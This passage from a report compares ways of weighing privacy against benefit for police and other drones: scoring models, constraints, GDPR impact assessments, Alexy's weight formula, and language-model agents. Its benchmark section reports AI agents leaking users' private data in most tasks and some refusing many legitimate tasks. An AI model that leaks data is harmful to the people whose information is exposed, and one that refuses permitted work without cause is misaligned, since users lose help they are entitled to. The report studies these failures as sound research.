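Raising the privacy weight to 3 stops the manhunt for the murderer (5 − 1.28 − 3 × 1.5 = −0.78) but not the patrol (5 − 1.28 − 3 × 0.75 = 1.47). This is the opposite of what Philpott and colleagues wanted. No privacy weight can stop the patrol and allow the manhunt, because the two have the same benefit, but the manhunt's infrared camera doubles the privacy harm per flight.

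The hobbyist could not fly under any privacy weight, because the safety harm of 1.38 alone exceeds his benefit of 1. Away from the airport, the safety harm falls to 6 × 0.08 = 0.48, and he could fly if the privacy weight were below about 0.69.

The urgency limit reverses the verdict on the patrol because routine surveillance, unlike looking for a murderer, isn't urgent. It doesn't distinguish the patrol from the hobbyist, though. Both are routine and have a privacy score of 0.75 per flight, so any limit that stops one also stops the other.

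Whether the ranking permits the patrol depends on what "allow" means in the definition of a principle. If the police keep the drone on the ground during the manhunt, they may allow a dangerous man to hurt someone, which ranks as worse than filming the neighbours. The same argument could justify the patrol, since a crime could always happen while nobody is watching. To rule out the patrol, the designer has to specify that only an identified danger counts. The hobbyist prevents no harm by flying, so keeping the drone on the ground ranks as better.

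The constraint limits total exposure, so it is the only rule in the table that accounts for how long the patrol lasts. The manhunt uses about 1,333 person-hours. The patrol would use 480,000, so the planner would cut it to a single hour over the district's 2,000 residents. If the hobbyist films 30 neighbours for ten minutes, he uses only 5 person-hours, and only the airport stops him. He could fly in a suburb without one, because the constraint doesn't require him to show that his hobby benefits anybody.

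Looking for undominated options does not settle any of the three cases. Flying has some benefit and staying on the ground does no harm to privacy, so neither dominates. The method is more useful for comparing versions of a mission. If the police can borrow a better-tested drone with the same camera and no delay or extra cost, that drone dominates the one they built.

### When to use a constraint

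Constraints work best when the harm can be counted but people haven't agreed how much benefit would justify it. A city can count person-hours of filming without deciding how many arrests would justify each hour. A constraint is also better than a weight on the harm when the operator estimates the benefit, because the operator can't get past the limit by overestimating the benefit. And for severe or irreversible harms, a designer may want the rule to forbid a violation however large the benefit.

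A penalty works better than a ban or a cap for small harms that every plan causes to some degree. Any flight across a city will film somebody, so a strict ban on filming people would rule out all such flights. Even a small penalty for each person filmed gives the operator a reason to choose a less crowded route, such as along a river. It also gives the operator a reason to keep reducing exposure when it is already low, whereas a cap gives none once exposure is below the limit.

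Fixed limits and trade-offs can be combined. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard" ethics, the fixed requirements of law and safety, and "soft" ethics, the choices that remain within them. In their example of an environmental monitoring drone, airspace rules are hard constraints, while the balance between data quality, wildlife and the privacy of nearby communities is soft. They want the drone to revise this balance during operation by negotiating between the people it affects, without reducing their values to a single utility function.

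Autili and colleagues say that their proposal, a research agenda, offers no concrete solution yet. A police drone that passes over thousands of people in a quarter of an hour could hardly negotiate with them. It would also need their preferences, and collecting these could itself invade their privacy, as Autili and colleagues acknowledge. Treating privacy as entirely soft is also questionable, because *Kyllo* in effect made a warrant a hard requirement for scanning a home with a thermal imager.

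Enforcing hard limits is closer to practice. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a method that starts from written social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. The method treats the system's possible ethical conditions as a space and steers the system to stay in the regions that comply with the rules. Someone still has to set the boundaries of these regions.

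A constraint still requires someone to weigh benefit against violation when setting the limit. A monthly cap of 2,000 person-hours allows the manhunt, while a cap of 1,300 would block it. Whoever chooses the higher cap has in effect judged that catching a murderer is worth 1,333 person-hours of filming.

Designers can calculate how much benefit a limit sacrifices to reduce the penalty. In the self-driving simulation, tightening the penalty limit from 9 to 6 increases this loss by 4.65 percentage points on the second trip but only 2.50 on the third, so the added loss is nearly twice as large on the second trip for the same three-point reduction. A weighted sum would apply the same rate of exchange between benefit and penalty on both trips, while the penalties varied. Designers who use constraints should calculate the loss for several typical missions, because a limit that looks strict may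 sacrifice almost no benefit, and a modest one may block a valuable flight.

### Injury and privacy

Severity is easier to estimate for self-driving cars. Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues developed an ethical planner that compares possible trajectories by the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause each road user. They estimate the harm from physical quantities such as speed and mass.

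Chen and colleagues do something similar for drones. Their formula for the risk to pedestrians at each point of a route is:

*risk = P(crash) × area hit × people per square metre × P(death if hit)*

Each factor has a physical meaning, and the product is an expected number of deaths, which is on a ratio scale. The last factor depends on the drone's energy when it hits the ground. Cawthorne and Devos cite estimates from 25 to 200 joules for the impact energy a person can withstand without serious injury. A drone of 1.38 kg, the mass that Chen and colleagues simulate, reaches about 200 joules after falling 15 m, ignoring air resistance (1.38 × 9.8 × 15 ≈ 203). The highest estimate is eight times the lowest, but crash tests can narrow that range.

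A designer can copy most of this formula for privacy. The probability that the camera is recording, times the area in view, times the density of people, gives the expected number of people filmed. But the last factor, the harm to each person, has no equivalent. Image resolution is the closest candidate, but it doesn't measure how much the recording matters to the person in it, and no physical test like a crash test could measure that.

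Even for cars, a designer can use a physical basis for severity to estimate how much a lower speed reduces the risk of death, but not to decide how much delay passengers should accept for this. Some car models also don't use a physical basis. Svegliato and colleagues chose penalties for neglected duties without deriving them from injury data, so the same difficulty with severity arises in their simulated car as in the value model.

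### Limiting what the drone can do

Designers can avoid some of these comparisons by building a drone that can't cause the harm. Cawthorne and Devos call this capability caution, which means setting well-reasoned limits on a technology's capabilities during design. Their examples include a camera mount that can't point into the neighbour's yard and a camera module with face blurring that nobody can switch off.

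They apply the idea to a proposed Danish drone that would carry urgent blood samples about 25 km, mostly over the sea, from the island of Ærø to the city of Svendborg. The drone has no sensors that capture personal data, and a picture of a crossed-out camera indicates this. A geofence, or software-enforced boundary, keeps it inside approved corridors. The motor starts only when a correctly shaped sample is in the cargo bay, which makes the drone harder to use for anything else.

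A camera's resolution can be too low to identify anyone. With the lens assumed for the Turin map, an image 500 pixels wide falls below 70 pixels per metre at a distance of about 5 m (500 × 24/36 ÷ 70 ≈ 4.8), so a drone that stays farther away can't record a recognisable face by that standard. A governor then no longer has to weigh the risk of facial identification on each flight, but it still has to weigh everything else a blurry image reveals, such as whether anyone is at home.

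An airport example suggests that this could help in the manhunt. According to Cawthorne and Devos, the US Department of Homeland Security invited bids for body scanners in the early 2000s, and many companies offered systems that produced detailed images of naked bodies. The winning company's system instead marked possible contraband on a cartoon figure. A police drone could similarly mark person-sized heat sources on a floor plan and never show officers the images. Officers would still have to find out which heat source was the suspect, and police would still be scanning residents' homes, but nobody would watch the residents moving around in their bedrooms.

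Cawthorne and Devos discuss the drawbacks of limiting a drone's capabilities. Specialised drones are more expensive because manufacturers lose economies of scale, and developing many different models may take longer. Users may also dislike equipment that restricts them.

The limits come from a human judgement about which uses are worth having. The Danish team set the payload at 85 g, enough for two blood samples and their packaging. This keeps the drone small and light but rules out blood bags, which weigh a kilogram. Somebody had to decide that making the drone safer and harder to misuse mattered more than delivering blood for transfusions.

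If a drone's restrictions allow exceptions, someone must again make decisions about individual flights. Cawthorne and Devos suggest that manufacturers could let approved users bypass some restrictions. An airport, for example, could then use a drone inside the geofence to scare birds off a runway. If police could get similar approval to switch off face blurring, an official would have to decide whether each search justified the loss of privacy.

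## How law and standards score and balance privacy

Organisations in the EU already have to document decisions like these. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Turin map's multiplication of probability and impact comes from this kind of risk assessment, but in the law it is only one of several steps.

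### The impact assessment, step by step

Article 35(7) lists what an assessment must contain:

1. a description of the processing and its purposes
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
4. the safeguards and other measures that will deal with those risks

When European police look for a suspect, a separate directive on law enforcement applies instead of the GDPR. It also requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. It does not list necessity and proportionality among the things the assessment must cover, although it elsewhere permits only necessary processing.

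In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a common form for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). It took comments until 9 June and planned to finalise the form afterwards. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) puts the fields for necessity and proportionality before any rating of risk.

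The accompanying guidance, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), distinguishes harms that occur even when everything works as designed from harms that follow a fault, a mistake or an attack. An infrared camera that shows officers a resident in the bath has worked as designed, whereas a leak of the footage is a failure. The value model of Philpott and colleagues adds points for both kinds of harm to one total, which is how the manhunt gets a probability of 0.46 even though the camera is almost certain to scan somebody's home.

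Organisations choose their own rating method. The EDPB notes that scales often have two to five levels and that risk is usually likelihood times severity. The organisation may then adjust the result for factors such as a very large number of people or the presence of children. A footnote allows an exception for extremely serious harms, where the risk may be unacceptable however rarely the harm occurs. On two five-point scales, a rare catastrophe and a constant nuisance both score 5 (1 × 5 and 5 × 1), but an organisation could use this exception to refuse the first and accept the second. The exception works like one of the constraints in the previous section.

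The form ends with one of four decisions: abandon the processing, consult the data protection authority, proceed, or proceed once certain conditions are met. An organisation that cannot reduce a high risk but still wants to proceed must consult the authority.

### A template for drone operators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a drone version on its website, DroneRules.eu PRO's *Data Protection Impact Assessment Template*. The operator first works out whether the law requires a DPIA. Flying repeatedly or for a long time over the same area may count as systematic monitoring of a public space, which requires one. The constant patrol would need an assessment, while a single delivery probably would not.

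The operator then describes the flight, the equipment and everything that will happen to the data. The next step has nine forms for recording risks, under six headings: lawful basis and purpose, data minimisation, transparency, sharing, individual rights, and accuracy and security. For each risk, the operator enters its sources, its effects on individuals, its effects on the company and its clients, a likelihood and a severity. The operator then enters the safeguards and records whether each one eliminates the risk, reduces it or leaves it for the operator to accept, and whether the final effect on individuals is proportionate. The last step is a checklist for the pilots.

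The template gives no scale for likelihood or severity and no rule for combining them. Operators are also meant to consider harm to their own business when they judge severity, which makes the result ambiguous. If a flight's harm rates 4 out of 4 for residents and 1 out of 4 for the company, an operator who averages the two enters 2.5, which understates the harm to residents.

The forms include a question about whether the purpose requires personal data, but no field for comparing the drone with other ways of doing the job. The judgement about proportionality comes at the end, separately for each risk. An operator could therefore complete every form carefully, and add many safeguards, for a roof inspection that a person could have done with a ladder.

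Consultation with an authority can take up to eight weeks, and the authority can extend this by six. Police could not wait that long during a manhunt. But DroneRules.eu PRO says a single DPIA may cover a set of similar operations, so an operator can assess a whole type of mission in advance. This also suits the patrol, because the DPIA then covers the whole programme, which the value model never does.

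### How Portland reached "medium"

Completed assessments of police drones are more informative than blank forms. The city government of Portland, Oregon, publishes privacy assessments even though it isn't subject to the GDPR. Smart City PDX's *Portland Police Bureau Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Program Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) covers the whole programme and rates the worst-case risk as medium.

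The city rates severity as low, moderate, high or extreme. Likelihood has five levels, defined by how often the event is likely to happen: "possible" means every five years and "unlikely" means every 10 to 20. A risk matrix turns each pair into a rating of low, medium or high. The assessment rates 28 risks, and only four combinations occur:

| Severity | Likelihood | Number of risks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
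| High | Possible | 4 | Medium |
| High | Unlikely | 13 | Medium |
| Moderate | Possible | 1 | Medium |
| Moderate | Unlikely | 10 | Low for 8, medium for 2 |

The programme's overall rating is the worst rating among its 28 risks. None is rated high, so the programme is rated medium, and it would still be medium if one risk were medium and the other 27 were low. The four risks in the top row are violations of civil liberties through data collection, unnecessary flights over peaceful demonstrations, lack of transparency, and lack of oversight and credible audits.

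In the last row, poor-quality equipment and compensation for privacy breaches are inconsistently rated medium. Both are moderate and unlikely, and eight other risks with the same scores are rated low. The overall result doesn't depend on these two.

The rating depends much more on how the event is defined. Smart City PDX rates overuse of drones on particular groups or neighbourhoods as a high-severity but unlikely risk, on the grounds that drones are sent only in response to crimes. In Chula Vista, however, emergency calls produced this imbalance without anyone intending it. Portland's severity scale classes intentional unequal treatment as high and accidental unequal treatment as moderate. The assessors seem to have rated the intentional kind and judged it unlikely because nobody intends it. If they had rated the accidental kind, the severity would be moderate, but it could easily happen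 every year.

The severity scale also suits databases better than cameras. For individual privacy, "moderate" covers disclosure of non-financial, non-medical information, and "high" covers data sensitive enough to require action, such as managing the victim's credit report. Footage of a woman undressing contains no financial information, and the scale has no level for being watched. The assessment rates the recording of people's identity or activity as moderate.

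Smart City PDX recommends eight measures, including outside audits and more no-fly zones, but doesn't rate the risks that would remain if the police adopted them. The EDPB's form has a second round of rating for this purpose.

The ratings don't distinguish the manhunt from the patrol either, but the police bureau's written rules do, without using a score. Officers may fly a drone if they have a warrant, or if they have probable cause and the situation is too urgent to get one. The manhunt would probably qualify. The same rules prohibit "random or indiscriminate mass surveillance activities", which would rule out the patrol whether its risk was rated medium or low.

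### Two engineering standards

The British standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, adapts the vocabulary of machine safety. Its first edition, published in 2016 and replaced by a revised edition in 2023, defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given the frequency and severity of exposure to the hazard.

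Over the block of flats, the infrared camera is the hazard and the residents' loss of privacy is part of the harm. Including frequency improves on the value model, because the patrol exposes people far more often than the manhunt does. But the definition rates the severity of the exposure, while machine safety normally rates the severity of the harm. The difference matters for privacy because a two-second glimpse into a bedroom is a slight exposure that can do serious harm.

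The 2016 guide lists 20 ethical hazards, including loss of privacy, with advice on reducing each one. It does not set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the engineering association IEEE, is a standard for the design process. A team that follows it describes how people will use the system and who will be affected, then identifies the values at stake by considering the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties it involves. The team ranks these values and turns them into requirements that engineers can test. It then designs the system to reduce the risk of failing those requirements, and keeps a register that traces each one back to its value. The values hierarchy in the first section is a similar method, applied to a medical drone that had to land without a camera.

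The standard doesn't prescribe how high privacy should rank, so two companies could follow it faithfully and build very different drones. But following it produces a document in which a critic can find where one of them ranked speed above privacy.

### The fundamental rights assessment

The EU's AI Act adds another assessment. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the AI systems that the act classes as high-risk because of their purpose. The duty also covers anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has to describe:

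- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The organisation then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority. If a DPIA already covers some of these points, the new assessment supplements it.

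The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the Omnibus, an amending law, had moved the act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so Article 27 follows the earlier one. Police, however, already need the assessment to use live facial recognition in public places, because Article 5 requires it and has applied since February 2025.

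A route planner isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses, so the police might not need to do this assessment for the manhunt unless the drone also identified faces. Even when the assessment is required, the list in Article 27 doesn't include a score, the system's benefits or a test of necessity, so a police force could complete all six points without considering whether it needed the system.

### The order of the proportionality test

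Necessity comes from the proportionality test, which European courts use to decide whether an interference with a right is lawful. The interference must pass four stages in order:

1. It has a legitimate aim.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim.
3. It is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive means would work as well.
4. It is proportionate in the narrow sense, meaning that the gain justifies the loss.

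Only the fourth stage involves weighing. If a less intrusive means would work equally well, the measure fails at the third stage, however large its benefit. The EDPB therefore calls necessity a precondition for proportionality.

The value model starts at the fourth stage. If officers in the manhunt would find the suspect just as often with only a floor plan marking the heat sources, showing them the infrared pictures would be unnecessary and therefore unlawful, even if catching him were worth 500 points.

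The necessity test needs no exchange rate between privacy and safety, because it discards only dominated options.

The result depends on how strictly "as well" is read. If the infrared pictures give a 90% chance of finding the suspect and the floor plan gives 89%, on a strict reading the floor plan doesn't work as well, and the case goes on to the weighing stage. An operator can nearly always find a one-point difference. A city could avoid this problem by setting a required chance of success beforehand, say 85%, and choosing the least intrusive option that reaches it.

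The operator can also defeat the test by defining the aim narrowly. If the patrol's aim is to reach crimes quickly, drones that take off when someone calls may work as well, which would make the patrol unnecessary. If the aim is to deter criminals by being visible, drones on standby may work less well. If the police define the aim as watching the district continuously, only continuous watching can achieve it.

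### Alexy's weight formula

For the fourth stage, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a formula that looks rather like the ones in this report, in works including *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003). It divides the case for one principle by the case for the other:

*W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)*

For a drone, privacy goes in the numerator and public safety in the denominator. *I₁* is how seriously the flight interferes with privacy, and *I₂* is how seriously safety would suffer without the flight. *A* is the abstract weight of each principle, apart from the case at hand, and *R* is the reliability of the assumptions on each side. If *W* is above 1, privacy prevails and the flight is disproportionate; if it is below 1, safety prevails. If *W* is exactly 1, the result is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

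*I* and *A* have three grades: 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. The doubling reflects Alexy's view that a right resists interference more and more strongly as the interference grows. Reliability is 1 for a certain assumption, ½ for a plausible one and ¼ for one that is merely not evidently false. (Grades of 4, 2 and 1 would give the same *W*, because both lines would be four times as large.)

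Here is one way to grade the two police missions:

| | Manhunt | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with privacy | 4 | 4 |
| Abstract weight of privacy | 2 | 2 |
| Reliability | 1 | 1 |
| **Privacy** | **8** | **8** |
| Loss of safety without the flight | 4 | 2 |
| Abstract weight of life and safety | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability | ½ | ¼ |
| **Safety** | **8** | **2** |
| ***W*** | **1** | **4** |

Scanning people's homes and filming a district for a month both count as serious interferences. The assumption that the murderer is in the building is rated plausible because the police think he is there but haven't seen him. The patrol's effect on crime gets the lowest reliability rating because there is little evidence for it.

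The manhunt case ends in a stalemate. If an officer sees the suspect enter the building, the reliability rises to 1, *W* falls to ½ and the search may go ahead. But *I₂* depends on what would happen without the drone. If officers already surround the block and would probably catch him anyway, the loss without the flight might be only moderate, and *W* instead rises to 2. Defensible grades can therefore lead to any of the three possible verdicts.

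The patrol is a clearer case. Grading its interference as moderate lowers *W* to 2, which still rules it out, and three such changes in its favour would be needed to allow it. The formula treats the missions as Philpott and colleagues wanted, because whoever grades the patrol can consider its duration, and a benefit counts for less when the evidence for it is weak.

Because all the grades are powers of two, multiplying them amounts to counting steps. Raising the interference by one grade exactly offsets raising the reliability of the other side by one grade. This makes the formula less sensitive than the Turin map to the numbers used to label the grades. With 1, 3 and 9 in place of 1, 2 and 4, and thirds in place of halves, *W* would be 1 for the manhunt and 9 for the patrol, and neither verdict would change. The formula still assumes that a step is worth the same on every factor, which nobody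 has measured.

#### Calculation or argument

Critics object that such a formula makes a judgement look like a calculation. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, argued in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that balancing is a misguided search for precision and objectivity in disputes about rights, and that courts should argue about the moral questions directly. In the manhunt, writing ½ or 1 doesn't help to answer the contested question of whether the police have good enough reason to believe that the suspect is inside.

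Alexy replies that the formula shows the structure of an argument. He compares it to a logical deduction, whose form shows which premises the conclusion needs but doesn't prove them. Each number stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", and whoever makes the claim must give reasons for it. Someone who disagrees with the result can identify the claim they reject.

This is a good defence of a judge who uses the formula, since a judge hears both sides and publishes the reasons. It is weaker for an ethical governor, which multiplies the 4s and 2s stored in its software on every flight, even if the argument for those scores is years old or never took place.

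### Questions instead of scores

Aid organisations that use drones to map disasters and deliver medicine have a method for considering ethical values without using numbers. Wang, Christen and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Supporting value sensitivity in the humanitarian use of drones*, drawing on a literature review, existing guidance, expert consultations and two field studies. One field study examined a drone mapping project in a landslide area of Nepal after the 2015 earthquake. Interviews there revealed a tension between people's hopes for the technology and what it could provide.

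University of Zurich's *Framework for the Ethics Assessment of Humanitarian Drones (FEAHD)* starts from five values: optimising benefits and minimising harm, justice, respect for autonomy, governance standards, and humanitarian principles such as neutrality. Its main part is a chain of decisions:

- What is the role of drones in solving the problem?
- Is their use ethically justified here?
- What does the law require?
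- Does it fit the organisation's humanitarian mission?
- How should the team deploy them responsibly?

Each step has further questions, which teams use as prompts and needn't answer in full. The last part covers whether the organisation has the policies and advisers to handle ethical problems.

Several of the questions have no counterpart in any of the scoring models. These cover what earlier drone projects left behind in the area, who will be accountable if something goes wrong, and what the team will do instead if the community rejects the flights. In the value model, the residents' refusal would change none of the ten factors. The first question, which requires the team to define the problem before it chooses a drone, comes close to a test of necessity.

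However, the answers don't determine a decision. Two teams could answer every question honestly about the same village and make opposite decisions about whether to fly. Wang and colleagues intended the framework to support reflection, and it suits a project with weeks of preparation. Software that has to accept or refuse a mission before take-off could not use it.

### What a planner could take from the law

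A planner could run the necessity test as a filter before it compares benefit with harm. It would generate several routes, altitudes and camera settings, find those that reach the required chance of success, and keep the one with the least exposure. The police would have to set the required chance, but nobody would have to say how many homes' privacy an arrest is worth. A route planner only compares flights, so a person has to consider first whether officers could telephone the residents or knock on doors instead.

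It could also record the reasons for each approved flight by logging the alternatives the planner rejected, the grades it used, who entered those grades, and the evidence they relied on. Portland's police already publish the purpose, duration and outcome of each flight, along with the supervisor who approved it. A log wouldn't stop an official from choosing the lower of two defensible scores, but an auditor could see if the same official did so before every flight.

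Those records would allow the review that the GDPR requires when the risk changes. If officers graded the suspect's presence as certain before 50 searches but found him in only 20, a reliability of 1 would plainly be too high, and the city could lower the default. Few other inputs in these models can be checked against experience this way.

The planner could not make the judgements itself. Residents, police and judges may disagree about whether filming a district for a month is a serious interference or a moderate one, and the law lets them argue before someone with the authority to decide. A DPIA ends with a responsible official's approval, and the organisation has to seek the views of the people affected where appropriate. If a resident sued over the manhunt, the court would want to question whoever had graded the evidence as certain.

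## Language-model agents that weigh privacy by judgement

A language model might supply some of the judgement that a planner with stored grades lacks. The police department would describe the manhunt in ordinary words instead of scoring ten factors, and the language model would apply written principles to judge whether the drone may fly. The description could mention a warrant, the time of night or a women's refuge on the first floor, none of which the value model can record. Many language models now run as agents that can also act, for example by sending an email or planning a route, so they make decisions about privacy in the middle of other tasks.

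### Written principles

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a new version of its principles for them on 21 January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. The principles therefore shape the model, and an engineer can't look in a file to find how much weight the model gives privacy.

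Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* lists eight considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give a potential harm. Only three of them have a counterpart in the value model of Philpott and colleagues:

| Consideration | Nearest term in the value model |
|---|---|
| Probability that the action leads to any harm | Probability *L* |
| Difference the action makes, for example if the information is freely available anyway | None |
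| Severity, including whether the harm is reversible | Severity *M*, without reversibility |
| Breadth, or how many people the harm affects | Population density, one of four parts of *M* |
| Whether Claude causes the harm directly or helps someone who does | None |
| Consent | None |
| How responsible Claude is, for example if somebody deceived it | None |
| Vulnerability of the people involved | None |

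Several of the missing considerations matter in the manhunt. If officers in the building opposite can already see into the flats, the drone adds less harm. The residents' consent would remove much of the objection to filming them. The objection would be stronger if there were a refuge in the building. The Turin map handles such considerations a little better than the value model, because it gives higher scores to children's and health data and to irreversible harm.

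The value model has one score for social benefit, while Anthropic counts educational, creative, economic, emotional and social value, as well as the indirect benefit to the company. The costs Anthropic counts include harm to its reputation and legal position, much as the European template for drone operators includes harm to the operator's business. Anthropic says it doesn't otherwise want Claude to favour the company's interests.

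The rule for comparing the two sides is also looser, since Claude should avoid actions whose risks "clearly" outweigh their benefits. The value model has no such margin. With a poorly tested drone, it blocks the manhunt at 5.3 against 5, a difference few people would call clear. Anthropic also warns that refusing is never automatically safe, because an unhelpful answer has downsides too.

Anthropic's document for Claude lists "Individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance" among the values Claude has to weigh, in no particular order and without weights. Privacy is not one of the seven hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, which act as filters on what Claude may do. Two careful readers could therefore follow the document and disagree about the manhunt.

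In the document, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message, then choosing the response that works best as a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to plan a flight that hovers outside a particular bedroom window. Most may want to inspect the gutter, but a few stalkers among them could justify refusing, or offering a route that shows only the roof. The exercise covers the range of people who might make a request, but not repeated flights over the same district. An agent with no record of earlier flights couldn't tell the patrol's 360th flight from its first.

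Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models, not for drones, and concedes that training may not produce the behaviour it describes. Tests are needed to find out how agents actually handle private information.

### What agents disclose

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks. Each scenario fills six simulated apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list, with invented personal data. The agent receives a request, such as sending a colleague the office-supply entries from a shopping list that also contains personal items. The test uses Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, under which the same information may be appropriate to share with a relative but not with a colleague.

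For every scenario there is a list of items that the agent's message must include and a list that it must leave out. The agent completes the task if its message contains everything on the first list, and it leaks if the message contains anything on the second. It can do both at once. Here are six of the 15 agents, with all figures in per cent:

| Model | Completed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it didn't refuse |
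|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 41.9 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 15.4 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6 | 62.4 | 22.2 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 64.1 | 82.9 | 2.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

On average, the 15 agents completed 68.8% of the tasks and leaked in 67.9%. The last column corrects for refusals by dividing the leakage rate by the share of tasks the agent attempted. For GPT-5.4, this gives 18.8 / (1 − 0.419) ≈ 32.4. Its overall leakage rate is nearly as low as Claude Opus 4.7's, partly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks.

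Protecting privacy doesn't have to reduce task success. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than most of the agents that leaked far more. Across all 15 agents, those that completed more tasks tended to leak more, but the correlation (0.49, *p* = 0.06) may be due to chance.

Goel and Gurevych also tried three extra instructions on three of the models. The instruction that gave the highest task completion made the agent name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing. Average leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate filter model, which removed sensitive items from the finished message without knowing the task, also cut leakage, but it reduced completion from 63.3% to 22.5% because it deleted things the recipient needed. This is good evidence that context matters, and a list of sensitive words would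 presumably make the same mistake.

Agents leaked more often when they had to operate the apps themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. These rates are rough because there were so few runs, but they don't suggest that the main test exaggerates the problem for these two models.

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one language model holds private information and another seeks it. The holders shared information with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with others who had no right to it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ConfAIde, in which GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the rates above, because the tasks differ and GPT-4 is a much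 older model.

Developers can also train models to judge privacy better. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a model reason about whether each piece of information suits the context before disclosing it, then reinforces this reasoning through further training. *Loyal Agents* reports that training of this kind on a small synthetic dataset substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while maintaining task performance. But that paper is mainly about a harder situation, in which the other party deliberately probes for information to use against the agent's user. A stalker questioning a drone agent about a neighbour's movements would be similar.

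### Who decides what counts as a leak

These benchmarks also turn privacy into a number. Goel and Gurevych's test measures the share of scenarios with at least one leak. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 sent a user's whole to-do list to a colleague, including reminders about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague. The test counts both the same, although the second leak is surely worse.

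Goel and Gurevych use a severity score from 1 to 5, but only to find scenarios. They wrote 28 starting scenarios by hand. A language model repeatedly altered these, other models attempted the altered versions, and a judge model rated how serious any disclosure was. The search kept scenarios in which the models completed the task and leaked information. This makes the pool harder than ordinary use, and Goel and Gurevych advise using the leak rates to rank agents, not to estimate how often leaks happen in practice.

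The right answers therefore come from both researchers and language models. The researchers checked a sample of scenarios to see whether the requests were natural and the listed items were in the apps. Those checks don't establish that people would consider the disclosures inappropriate. On a tenth of the benchmark, two independent annotators agreed closely with the automatic scoring (Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is better evidence that the messages were scored correctly than that the norms behind the lists are right.

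Nora's case is open to dispute. The user had asked the agent to check the to-do list and send her "the remaining" items, and all 12 items remained. Some users would be annoyed that the agent told a colleague about the vet, while others would say it did as they asked. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that such judgements may vary between cultures, organisations and users. Surveys could supply better-supported norms, and researchers have used crowdsourcing for this since at least 2016. *Position* (2025) objects more generally that researchers apply contextual integrity to language models inadequately.

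A similar benchmark for police drones could require an agent's report to include the heat source that might be the suspect and omit the resident in the bath. It would still test only what the agent discloses. The camera has already filmed the resident by the time the agent writes the report, so an agent could get a perfect score without ever refusing an unjustified flight.

### Drones planned by language models

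In most proposals, a language model doesn't fly the drone. In their 2026 survey of drone dispatch, Han and colleagues recommend using it to interpret the mission, look up rules, run conventional planning software and explain the result to an operator. Other software should check that the plan is physically possible.

The survey describes privacy risks that a camera-based model like the Turin map would miss. A drone may send a short written summary instead of its video, but "one person alone on the third-floor balcony" can reveal as much as a picture. An agent that stores records of previous missions may also keep targets, failed routes and operators' instructions longer than necessary. Han and colleagues want drones to keep private sensor data separate from what they may share, and to filter messages before sending them to other drones. They also want a safety or privacy check on every action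 a language model proposes, and human approval when privacy is at stake.

A smaller model on the drone would keep sensitive data out of the cloud, but Han and colleagues warn that it would handle complex instructions less well. An operator might therefore have to choose between exposing more data and relying on weaker judgement.

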